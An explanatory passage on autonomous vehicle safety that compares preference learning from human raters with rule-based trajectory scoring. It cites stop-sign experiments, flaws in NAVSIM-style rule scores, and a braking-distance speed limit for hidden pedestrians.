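Some developers may prefer not to let raters decide how much a collision matters. *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, by Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, shows what can go wrong when raters do decide. Four people compared 50 pairs of simulated approaches to a stop sign, all of them legal. The researchers then tested whether programs trained on these choices would prefer a legal approach to an illegal one.

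| Method | Chose the legal approach after training on legal clips only | After training on some illegal clips too |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 17% | 94% |
| Standard classifier | 15% | 98% |
| Method with the rule built in | 100% | 100% |

The first two methods did much worse than guessing when trained only on legal clips. They may have learned to favor a quality people liked, such as a gentle approach, that was even stronger in the illegal clips. Adding illegal clips to the training data eliminated most of the wrong choices, but a few remained.

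Karagulle and colleagues' method gives each trajectory a positive score if it obeys the rule and a negative one if it doesn't. If the rule is to stay at least one metre from pedestrians, a gap of 1.5 metres scores 0.5 and a gap of 0.8 metres scores −0.2. The method can multiply these scores by positive weights to fit people's preferences, but no positive weight can make a negative score positive. If a rater prefers a trajectory that breaks the rule over one that obeys it, the method can't fit that answer and fits as many of the others as it can.

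The result is strong evidence that clips of good driving alone don't teach a program to avoid bad driving. It is weaker evidence about collisions, because the test used only a stop sign, which is easy to write as a rule. The 100% figure also follows from how the researchers built the method, so it doesn't show that the rule was the right one.

Rules can also miss context. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may need to leave the road partly to avoid an emergency, which a common rule-based score penalises heavily. Time to collision is also hard to calculate for a flock of birds. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) reports that a planner that ignored all other road users scored 79.6 on a rule-based score from NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded traffic, while recorded human driving scored 74.0. The researchers attribute this result to a flaw in the scoring.

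There are good reasons not to judge driving as a whole by a fixed formula, but they don't justify letting raters vote on whether hitting a cyclist is acceptable. A developer could use a rule to reject any trajectory that would hit a person when another trajectory wouldn't, then ask raters to judge the rest, including when it is reasonable to cross a line or leave the road. The rule would work only if the car detected the person.

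Hidden hazards need a different kind of rule. A developer could require the car to drive slowly enough to stop in time if someone stepped out. With the reaction time and braking from the van example, a car could travel at 33 km/h if a child might appear 15 metres ahead, but only 14 km/h if the distance were 5 metres. On a street lined with parked cars, the 14 km/h limit could apply almost everywhere. Someone would still have to decide how much delay to accept in return for less risk.
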